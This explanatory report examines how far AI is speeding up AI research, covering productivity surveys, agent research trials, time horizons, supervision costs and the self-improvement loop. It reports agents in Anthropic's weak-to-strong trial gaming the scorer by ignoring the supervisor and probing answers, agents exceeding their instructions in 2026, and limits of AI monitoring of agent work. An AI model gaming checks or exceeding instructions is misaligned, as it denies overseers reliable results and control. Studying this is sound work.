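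The fourfold estimate comes closer to measuring useful output, because Anthropic asked staff about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude most of the extra jobs people take on because AI makes them easy. But respondents had to imagine working without any AI, and many had not worked that way for months. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

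METR's survey shows how a gain in speed can differ from a gain in value. Suppose that with AI our researcher finishes in one week what would have taken her three weeks alone. Half of that work, measured by the time it would have taken her without AI, was an interactive dashboard that she would never have built by hand and that adds almost nothing to her project. She worked three times as fast, but the value of her week's work rose by only about half. Extra work like this is common. In an earlier survey of its staff, Anthropic found that 27% of Claude-assisted work was on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. The speed-up can also understate the gain in value when AI makes possible something important that a person could not have done at all.

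Even the value figures may be too high. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. AI has improved greatly since then, but people may still be poor judges of how much it helps them. In the new survey, METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two of them had public work that METR could inspect, and it concluded that both had overstated their gain. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and rightly lowered their estimates, but they may instead have overcorrected, do different kinds of work, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be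 overrepresented.

Experiments now tend to underestimate the speed-up from AI. For a later study, METR paid developers $50 an hour to do some of their tasks without AI, and a growing number refused to take part on those terms. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR (2026) therefore regards its measured effect as a likely lower bound, since the people and tasks that gain most from AI are missing. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses a third method, which overestimates the speed-up. It estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on AI-assisted tasks for seven METR staff, but it covers only the tasks people chose to give to AI, and the author believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

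Coding can speed up far more than the delivery of finished products. Suppose AI lets a software company write code 2.8 times as fast, but the company releases only 30% more software. If nothing else has changed, Amdahl's law implies that coding originally made up about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest would be tasks such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting it ready for users.

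That calculation assumes the additional code is as useful as the old code, and it may not be. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that more code exists than ever, but less code now reaches production. It also reports that the success rate of software builds, which automatically assemble and test code, fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years.

Similar arithmetic can reconcile the fourfold estimate at Anthropic with the company's finding of no sustained doubling. If staff do their work four times as fast, but more than a third of the time it took to make progress had gone on other things, such as waiting for training runs, the overall pace would less than double. Anthropic's automation index is also roughly consistent with this. If the 26% of work that Claude led in August had needed no human time at all, the pace could have risen to at most 1.35 times its old level at *s* =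 0 and about 1.8 times at *s* = 0.5. People still supervised that work, which lowers the figure, but AI also sped up much of the other 74%, which raises it.

The September finding is fairly weak evidence about the exact pace, because a laboratory could truthfully report it whether it was moving 1.2 or 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic says that external testing supported its conclusion. METR (2026) had tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten working days, asking whether the model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR wrote its own summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off. Recent gains could also have gone unnoticed, because a month of faster research may not produce a better model until several months later.

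METR's respondents expect the effect to keep growing. The median respondent said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

### How small could the human share become?

All these ceilings depend on how much work has to stay with people, which nobody seems to have measured. In Anthropic's earlier staff survey, most employees said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20% of their work to Claude, which at *s* = 0 puts the ceiling between 1 and 1.25. In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic described setting the direction as a single-digit percentage of the work. If that were all people had to do, the ceiling would be at least 11. This ceiling is much higher because it rests on a guess at what might be left for people in the end, whereas the survey covered what staff felt able to hand over at the time.

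Better time records would help estimate this limit, but they show how many hours people spend on the work, not how many it requires, so part of what looks like a technical limit may be habit. If a researcher spends a fifth of her week in meetings about which experiments to run, Amdahl's law limits her speed-up to a factor of 5, even if automation reduces the rest of her work to no time. If she could settle the same questions in half the time, the limit would be 10.

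Since the 1970s, economists have compared similar organisations, such as hospitals or bank branches, to find those that get the most from their staff and equipment. Applying the same methods to AI research teams would show the least human time that any team had needed for a given result, although a better-organised team might need less. A company could learn more by giving teams similar projects, randomly limiting the hours that people may spend on them, and seeing at what point the results get worse. Until someone does this, a confident figure for the ceiling is mostly a guess about *f*. CSET similarly considers the evidence as a whole insufficient for forecasting the automation of AI research, and warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

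Some people doubt that the last few percent of tasks will delay full automation for long. One forecast is that AI research would go from 99% automatable to fully automated in about a day, because a laboratory at 99% would already be working extremely fast and could apply that speed to the remaining tasks. Suppose those tasks would take today's researchers five years to automate. A laboratory working 100 times as fast would need 18 days, and one working 10,000 times as fast would need less than five hours. The one-day forecast therefore assumes either that the remaining problems are easy or that the laboratory gets close to a 10,000-fold speed-up.

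A laboratory's research could run without its staff even if it dismissed no one, and it would have done most of its reorganising on the way to 99% automation. Both points weaken the common objection that no business can reorganise in a day. Dismissing staff does take months in many countries, and earlier industrial changes took a decade or more.

A stronger objection is that faster research would help much more with some of the remaining tasks than with others. If AI only lacks a skill that better training could supply, automating the last task could take a day. It could take years if that task is approving a large training run and the company is still waiting for a reason to trust AI with it. A laboratory can simulate a kind of failure that happens once a year, but it may have to wait for a real one to learn whether its AI systems can cope.

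## Research tasks that AI still does badly

AI is weakest at research tasks whose results nobody can check quickly. Much of its recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful answers and so works best when a computer can check them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work that suits the method badly, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

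Several parts of our researcher's job fit that description. She had to decide that her idea about the order of training data was worth weeks of testing, and she may never learn what a rival idea would have produced. If the small model improves, she must work out whether the new order caused it or she was lucky with the random numbers that start each run. If three versions fail, she must decide whether to try a fourth or start over.

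It is also hard to explain why a large training run has finished normally but produced a slightly worse model than expected. Any of a hundred changes could be responsible, and no laboratory can afford to repeat the run without each of them in turn. A crash is much easier to diagnose because it is obvious and a fix either stops it or doesn't, which is why Claude could trace Anthropic's crashing jobs to a debugging setting. In a July study of agents that speed up training, METR (2026) noted that the effect of a new pretraining method on a frontier model may stay unclear until a company has spent millions of dollars on computing. Outsiders can't create a subtle fault in a large run as a test, so how well AI would diagnose one is largely unknown.

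### Two questions from unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing AI on a whole research project. The team gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about how to detect when the data reaching a model has drifted from the data it was built to handle. An agent had to answer each question and write a paper, which was then reviewed by an author of the original study, who knew the question well.

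Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate budget for chips, and web access. The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults on rented chips. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about this work had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Their literature reviews impressed the authors, and even the agents' opening hypotheses resembled the authors' initial ones.

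The agents' problems began when their hypotheses failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches on small or artificially altered datasets, rejected them all within 14 hours, and tried no others in the remaining hundred or so hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no signal inside the model could work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap". Six weak experiments can show only that those methods did badly, not that every other method would.

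The agents also had an AI reviewer, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. It did not recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. If AI can recognise a bad paper more reliably than it can write a good one, a company could use the AI reviewer's verdicts as a training signal. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

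A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, on OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same way. The agent improved on the earlier run by finding a suitable real-world dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed one towards its negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They have published the reviews, along with the agent's paper and logs for one of the two questions, so other experts can check whether the verdict was too harsh.

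### Choosing the next step

Most research decisions are smaller than abandoning a project, and Anthropic has tested whether Claude makes some of them better than its staff do. The company took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that temporarily led the session astray. Claude models were shown each session up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

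Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong for this test, so a model could win by proposing almost anything more sensible than a known mistake. A score above 50% therefore does not show that Claude is a better judge than a researcher. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Nobody has measured how often each kind of moment occurs in real research, but if they were equally common, a model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would win 42% overall.

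The rise in score from one model to the other is more informative, because both were tested on the same moments. With 129 comparisons, chance could move each score by about eight points either way, so the true improvement may be well above or below 13 points. The judge also knew where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody had carried out the model's suggestion, which might have sounded sensible and still wasted time.

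### Problems that come with a score

Claude has done far better on research problems with a precise measure of success. In Anthropic's trial on supervising a strong model with a weaker one, for example, its agents scored 97% and two human researchers scored 23%, though the two groups had different assignments. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) reports that the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then had five days to invent their own methods, and could submit as many attempts as they liked to a server that scored them.

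People also gave each copy a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that copies without such directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers did.

The agents were less reliable at producing valid results. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor. Others discovered the right answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries, but a company that wants to remove people from research would need a scoring system that catches such tricks without human help.

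Some of the honest methods worked only on the kind of data the agents had used to find them. The best one, discovered on chat data, scored 94% on maths and 47% on code. The second best scored 75% on maths but made performance on code worse. When Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues tried only that one method, and they suspect that they implemented it poorly.

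They also question how much "research taste" matters, since agents that can test many ideas cheaply may find the good ones by chance. This works only if the tests can separate good ideas from bad ones. Anthropic admits it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and both accounts predict that designing the tests will become the hard part.

### What agents and people achieve per dollar

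The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. It also has a clear score, but people have already found the easy improvements. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR used the contest to compare the value for money of agents and people. It interviewed two prolific contributors and asked a Claude model to estimate the work behind each record. Both methods suggested that a 1% speed-up takes a person very roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the 78th record. METR defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same speed-up. The agent is better value than the person below that budget and worse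 value above it.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5% and an expenditure horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 followed with about 1% and $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their code, so their horizons were zero. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a speed-up of about 4%.

The dollar figures are uncertain because they depend on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% speed-up costs $1,000 of human work, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted much of that money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that METR tested neither the newest models nor people working with AI, which is how most research now happens.

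The kind of improvement may matter more than the cost. The maintainer of the speedrun would accept about 70% of the ideas from the two best models, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for training other models. METR (2026) sorted the contest's records in April by depth and origin and found that people had contributed deep ideas throughout. One was Muon, a new way of updating a model's weights during training. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that Muon cut the training time by 21% and that developers have since used it in far larger models. Two AI-contributed records described in the paper cut the time by about 1% each.

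### Why agents gain quickly and then stall

Cunningham and Shetty compare improving an algorithm to picking apples. A robot picks faster than a person for the same money, but it can reach only the lower branches. If λ is the share of apples within its reach, then:

share of apples left = λe^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − λ)e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

Here *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. If a laboratory spends nothing on people, the second term stays at 1 − λ however much the laboratory spends on agents.

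Suppose there are 100 possible improvements, 30 of them within an agent's reach, and the agent finds those ten times as fast per dollar as a person. With *r*ₕ at 0.1 and *r*ₐ at 1 per $1,000, each working alone would find:

| Money spent | Improvements found by a person | Improvements found by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | 19 |
| $3,000 | 26 | 29 |
| $5,000 | 39 | 30 |
| $10,000 | 63 | 30 |

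The person overtakes the agent at about $3,400 of spending, which is the agent's expenditure horizon in this example. A second copy of the agent would add almost nothing, because it would find little that the first had not already found. A sensible laboratory would switch to people even earlier, after about $1,350, when an extra dollar starts to achieve more if spent on a person than on the agent.

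METR saw the same pattern in an older set of research-engineering problems. Every agent beat the human experts when both had two hours, but the experts pulled ahead when they had eight. The model also explains why an agent's score depends on who worked on the problem before it. The 78th NanoGPT record already contained some AI-made improvements, which probably left less for METR's agents to find.

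A stall lasts only until a better AI model can find improvements that the previous one couldn't. Progress can then sustain itself without further human work if those improvements expand what the next model can find by even more, but it fades if they expand it by less. The outcome depends on how many improvements are just beyond what current AI can find. The apple-picking model can't be used to estimate that number, because it defines a low apple as any improvement an agent can find. It describes a stall well afterwards but can't predict which tasks will cause one.

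### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a person needs to do it. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR times skilled people on most of them. An AI model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%. A horizon of eight hours therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI system works.

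A model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon because the curve of success rate against task length slopes gently. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. Moving from even odds at 50% to four-to-one odds of success at 80% takes ln 4 ÷ 0.6, or about 2.3, halvings of task length, which makes the task about five times shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about eight hours. Extending the same curve to 99% gives only 12 minutes, though METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

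AI fails at some tasks far more often than at others of the same length. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A longer horizon therefore does not guarantee that AI can do every shorter task, and a few short tasks that it always fails could hold up a project it can mostly do.

The measure has also become harder to apply as models have improved. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and by May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate because a person has to complete each one to establish how long it takes, which can mean a week of work.

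METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), has raised this ceiling. Newsroom America reports that it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach four-week tasks in about seven months, and METR would soon need longer tasks again.

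### Is the long tail shrinking?

Optimistically, these results suggest that AI is improving on the long tail along the same trend as on everything else, only later. The time horizon curve gives a rough estimate of the delay. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months and the curve's slope stays the same, the 80% horizon will reach today's 50% horizon in about nine months. Other measures have improved quickly too. On NanoGPT, agents made no real progress with GPT-5, but a small and useful amount with GPT-5.5. The Decoder also points to ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games without instructions, so they must explore and revise their plans. Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the two rejected papers, scored 1.5% on it, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

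The opposing view is that researchers test AI on work they can score, so a rising trend is weak evidence about work they can't. METR's November update supports this view. Models were asked to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal data at OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than in benchmarks. He also finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Part of that difference could be because staff give AI messier tasks as it improves.

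Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, in its October assessment of Anthropic, found the company improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR cautioned that the index behind this estimate consists of tasks that are easy to check, and so may overstate the real improvement.

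The evidence that AI is behind on the long tail is fairly strong, but there is very little evidence on how fast it is catching up. METR found that no AI-designed evaluation was useful, but this result comes from a single date, and designs could improve a great deal before any became useful. Anthropic's next-step comparison is the only test of research judgement that follows models over time. It shows improvement, but it covers choices within a session rather than the choice of what to study.

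It is also unclear how much progress depends on the tasks AI still does badly. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most advances come from enlarging something, finding what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research of the kind they tested. They plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, which would begin to show a trend. But Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so a poor result from it would not show what the company's own researchers can achieve with an unrestricted model.

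## What supervision costs, and when it could end

Handing a task to AI saves a researcher time only if instructing the AI and dealing with its mistakes take less time than doing the task. Suppose a task would take our researcher *D* hours. She needs *I* hours to explain it to an AI agent and *C* hours to check the result, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If she has to do the whole task herself whenever the agent fails, delegating pays when:

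*I* + *C* + (1 − *p*)*D* < *D*

Suppose a researcher delegates an eight-hour task that needs half an hour of instruction and an hour of checking, and does it herself if the agent fails. She would spend an average of 5.5 hours on it if the agent succeeds half the time, 3.1 hours if it succeeds 80% of the time and 1.9 hours if it succeeds 95% of the time.

The rule simplifies to *p* > (*I* + *C*)/*D*, so an agent that succeeds 19% of the time is worth using on this task. On a two-hour task with the same instruction and checking times, it would have to succeed 75% of the time. Long tasks are therefore the most attractive to delegate if checking them doesn't take much longer, but AI also fails at them most often.

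As agents become more reliable, supervision makes up more of the time a task still takes. At a 95% success rate, our researcher spends 1.5 of her 1.9 hours instructing and checking. A perfect agent would save her another 24 minutes, while halving her supervision time would save 45. By Amdahl's law, she can't speed up this task by more than a factor of 5.3 unless supervision takes less time.

The rule leaves out the cost of running the agent. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October 2026, at the prices it charges customers. At the $150 an hour METR used to value human work, that would pay for 16 hours of a person's time.

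It also leaves out tasks that an agent can finish with some help. Suppose the agent completes our eight-hour task alone 35% of the time, needs an extra hour of her help 40% of the time, and fails the other 25% of the time. Delegating then takes her 3.9 hours on average. It would take her 6.7 hours if she had to redo every task that the agent couldn't finish alone.

### How much AI finishes without help

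This kind of rescue was common at OpenAI when it announced its "automated research intern" in September. OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. The company defines the intern as a system that works "under human direction", so its need for supervision is consistent with the claim. But the claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements and doesn't mean that the system can replace a junior researcher. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher that OpenAI wants by 2028 would set its own research questions and need less human input or supervision.

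In November, OpenAI estimated how often agents succeed with no help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the gain. The rate also varied by type of work, at 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 35% for those that involved launching them.

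In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam drew a sceptical conclusion from the September data. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. He estimated that their unaided 80% horizon, the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time, was roughly 15 minutes for January to July, whereas METR's tests had given Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of three hours. After the November update, Naam estimated 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine at Google. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools.

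Naam argues that research without people would require AI to complete many such tasks in a row. If a project had 20 steps and an agent got each one right 86% of the time, it would get all 20 right 5% of the time. An agent that noticed and repaired its own mistakes would do much better. The data may also understate what agents can do alone, since researchers sometimes step in because they have changed their minds or are in a hurry, not because the agent would have failed.

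Longer tasks can be worth delegating even when an agent's unaided horizon is short. Our eight-hour task becomes worth delegating at a 19% success rate, even without any rescues, and OpenAI's October success rate on four- to eight-hour tasks was well above that, at 35%. This helps explain why researchers rely so heavily on agents that often fail. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

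### Failures that nobody notices

Some bad work looks good, so our researcher's check may miss failures that we have so far assumed it catches. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If our researcher believes a false result about the order of training data, her colleagues might spend weeks building on it.

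Let *c* be the share of failures that her check catches and *L* the number of hours that each missed failure eventually costs. The average cost of delegating becomes:

*I* + *C* + (1 − *p*)[*cD* + (1 − *c*)*L*]

The right-hand column below assumes that she misses one failure in ten and that each miss wastes 80 hours.

| Agent's success rate | Hours if she catches every failure | Hours if she misses one in ten |
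|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 2.3 |

At a 50% success rate, she would now do better to spend the eight hours on the task herself. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the agent, because she also makes mistakes that nobody notices.)

Her hour of checking is worthwhile as long as *C* < (1 − *p*)*c*(*L* − *D*). With the same numbers, she could stop once the agent fails at fewer than one task in 65. But if a missed failure would ruin a training run and waste 8,000 hours of work, she should keep checking until the agent fails at fewer than one task in about 7,200.

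Such a low failure rate is hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident of it, a laboratory would need to see an agent complete about 21,600 tasks without a failure. The laboratory would also have to know that its checks had missed no failures and that future tasks would resemble past ones. An agent could therefore be reliable enough to work unsupervised long before anyone had good evidence that it was.

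### When output grows faster than review

Even quick checks add up when AI produces much more work, as Anthropic found with code review. Researchers have measured in detail how review changed at a software company outside the AI frontier when its output doubled.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44 a month, up from 21, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored.

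The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews also became more cursory. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the median reviewer approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before.

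For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 by April 2026. People looked at roughly 211 of those, up from 89, but the number that no person looked at rose from 11 to about 99.

Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that were later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence that human review had become unnecessary. The reversal rate doesn't measure outages or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, and developers may have given AI the safer changes. The drop in human comments is also ambiguous, since reviewers may have been overwhelmed, or the AI reviewer may already have caught the faults they used to point out.

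This problem may be worse for AI researchers, because a research conclusion is usually harder to check than a change to an app. In October, OpenAI's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. At that rate, a researcher who spent a full eight-hour day only supervising would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, more than a tenth of researchers were running at least 16 agents at once by mid-October.

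Supervision has not stopped progress so far. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in capabilities. Staff who used the company's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, yet Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier. The time people spend on review may explain part of that gap.

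### Checking by sample and by machine

A laboratory can reduce the time people spend on supervision by checking only a sample of the work. Suppose its agents produce 10,000 results a day, of which 100 are faulty. If people check a random 5%, they will find about five of the faulty results and miss the other 95. Sampling gives a good estimate of how often agents fail but catches few of the failures. Missing most faults is acceptable when the result is untidy code, but not when it could ruin a training run.

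Alternatively, an AI system could check everything and pass suspicious cases to people. If it flags 90% of the faulty results and 5% of the sound ones, people will have 585 cases to examine instead of 10,000, and only ten faulty results will get through. But if the agents' output grows twentyfold, people will have 11,700 cases a day, more than when they checked everything themselves. Automated checking reduces total human work only if the share of cases sent to people falls faster than output rises.

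At Anthropic, that share appears to be tiny. About 50 cases a week reach people, while Raj said about 30,000 agents were at work on the company's main internal platform at any given time. If both figures cover the same agents, people see one case for roughly every 100,000 hours of agent work. A small team could handle that many cases, but the count doesn't include problems that nobody escalated. To find out how many there are, people could plant known faults or examine a sample of the cases the system had passed. They would then be supervising the checker instead of the agents. Another AI system could do that too, but if all the systems came from the same model, they might all miss the same faults.

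A company could also require human approval only for actions it can't undo. In an Anthropic study of how people use agents, reported by the AI newsletter Latent Space, a person appeared to be involved in about 73% of the agents' tool calls, which are actions such as running a command or sending a message. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. If people approved only those, they would be involved in about 99% fewer calls. But 30,000 agents each making one tool call a minute would still generate 240 approval requests a minute.

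AI has made some human help unnecessary. OpenAI reports that several of its teams used to hold sessions to help researchers fix their experiments, that attendance fell during 2026, and that one team has stopped holding them. AI should take over this kind of work early, because the researcher can see at once whether the experiment runs.

Some researchers have moved from doing research to making AI safer, much as driverless-car companies replaced drivers with remote staff. AI agents at leading companies exceeded their instructions several times in 2026. At OpenAI, documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because existing researchers moved into it. Much of that work is research rather than supervision, but the increase shows that more capable agents can create work for people as well as remove it.

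### Why people might stay

The most obvious reason to keep people involved is that AI makes mistakes, and better models would make fewer of them. OpenAI's researchers complain that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that people must review closely before using it on a larger scale. But Infobae reports that one of them had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer. As models improve, supervision should end first for tasks where mistakes do little harm and are quick to spot. At the company that He and colleagues studied, some code already reaches the product without human review.

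Rare disasters are a more lasting reason for human supervision. Better models make a disaster less likely on any given task, but companies respond by giving the models larger assignments and more access, which makes each failure more damaging. If the chance of failure falls tenfold while the possible loss grows tenfold, a human check is worth as much as before. Companies can limit the damage without better models, for example by restricting what agents can access or by keeping backups.

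Legal responsibility depends more on institutions than on models. If an AI system causes harm, a court can hold the company or its managers liable but can't usefully punish the software. A company can take on this liability without having a person check every result, just as manufacturers are already responsible for goods that no employee has inspected individually. A good safety record would make companies and their insurers more willing to accept the risk. But where a law or contract requires a person to approve a decision, that approval will be needed until the rule changes, however good the models become.

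Finally, people may want to decide for themselves where AI research goes. OpenAI says that whether and how to proceed towards full recursive self-improvement must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". This reason for supervision would remain even if AI made better decisions than people.

But they could leave people with very little control. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a future that Anthropic considers possible, in which AI does most of the development, people still set the direction, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 100,000. Each person would direct the equivalent of 1,000 workers and, in a 40-hour week, would have 2.4 minutes to think about what each one is doing.

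Human control would also take up a larger share of research time as research sped up. Suppose a laboratory always takes one day to decide what to do after a major experiment. If the experiment takes a month, waiting for people accounts for about 3% of the total time. If AI cuts the experiment to an hour, waiting accounts for 96%, and a competitor that lets AI decide immediately could work about 25 times as fast.

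## Whether AI research could speed itself up without the rest of the economy

AI research speeds itself up when better algorithms make AI systems more capable and those systems then find the next improvements sooner. No step in this loop requires a robot, a new factory or a paying customer. AI progress could therefore accelerate without changes in the rest of the economy, provided that each round of improvement contributes enough to bring about the next and laboratories can keep making discoveries with the chips they already have.

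### How strong the loop has to be

An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computing power to reach the same result. Cunningham and colleagues measure efficiency by the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms reduced that amount by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

Such gains tend to get harder to find, because researchers try the easy ideas first. Industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate. For AI progress to keep accelerating by itself, AI must add research effort faster than the remaining ideas get harder. Cunningham and colleagues express this condition as a product:

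*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

- The return to research, *r*, is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve if research effort rises by 1% and stays there.
- The response of research effort to capability, *e*, is the proportional rise in effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks.
- The response of capability to algorithms, *c*, is the number of points a model gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient (one unit on a natural-log scale).

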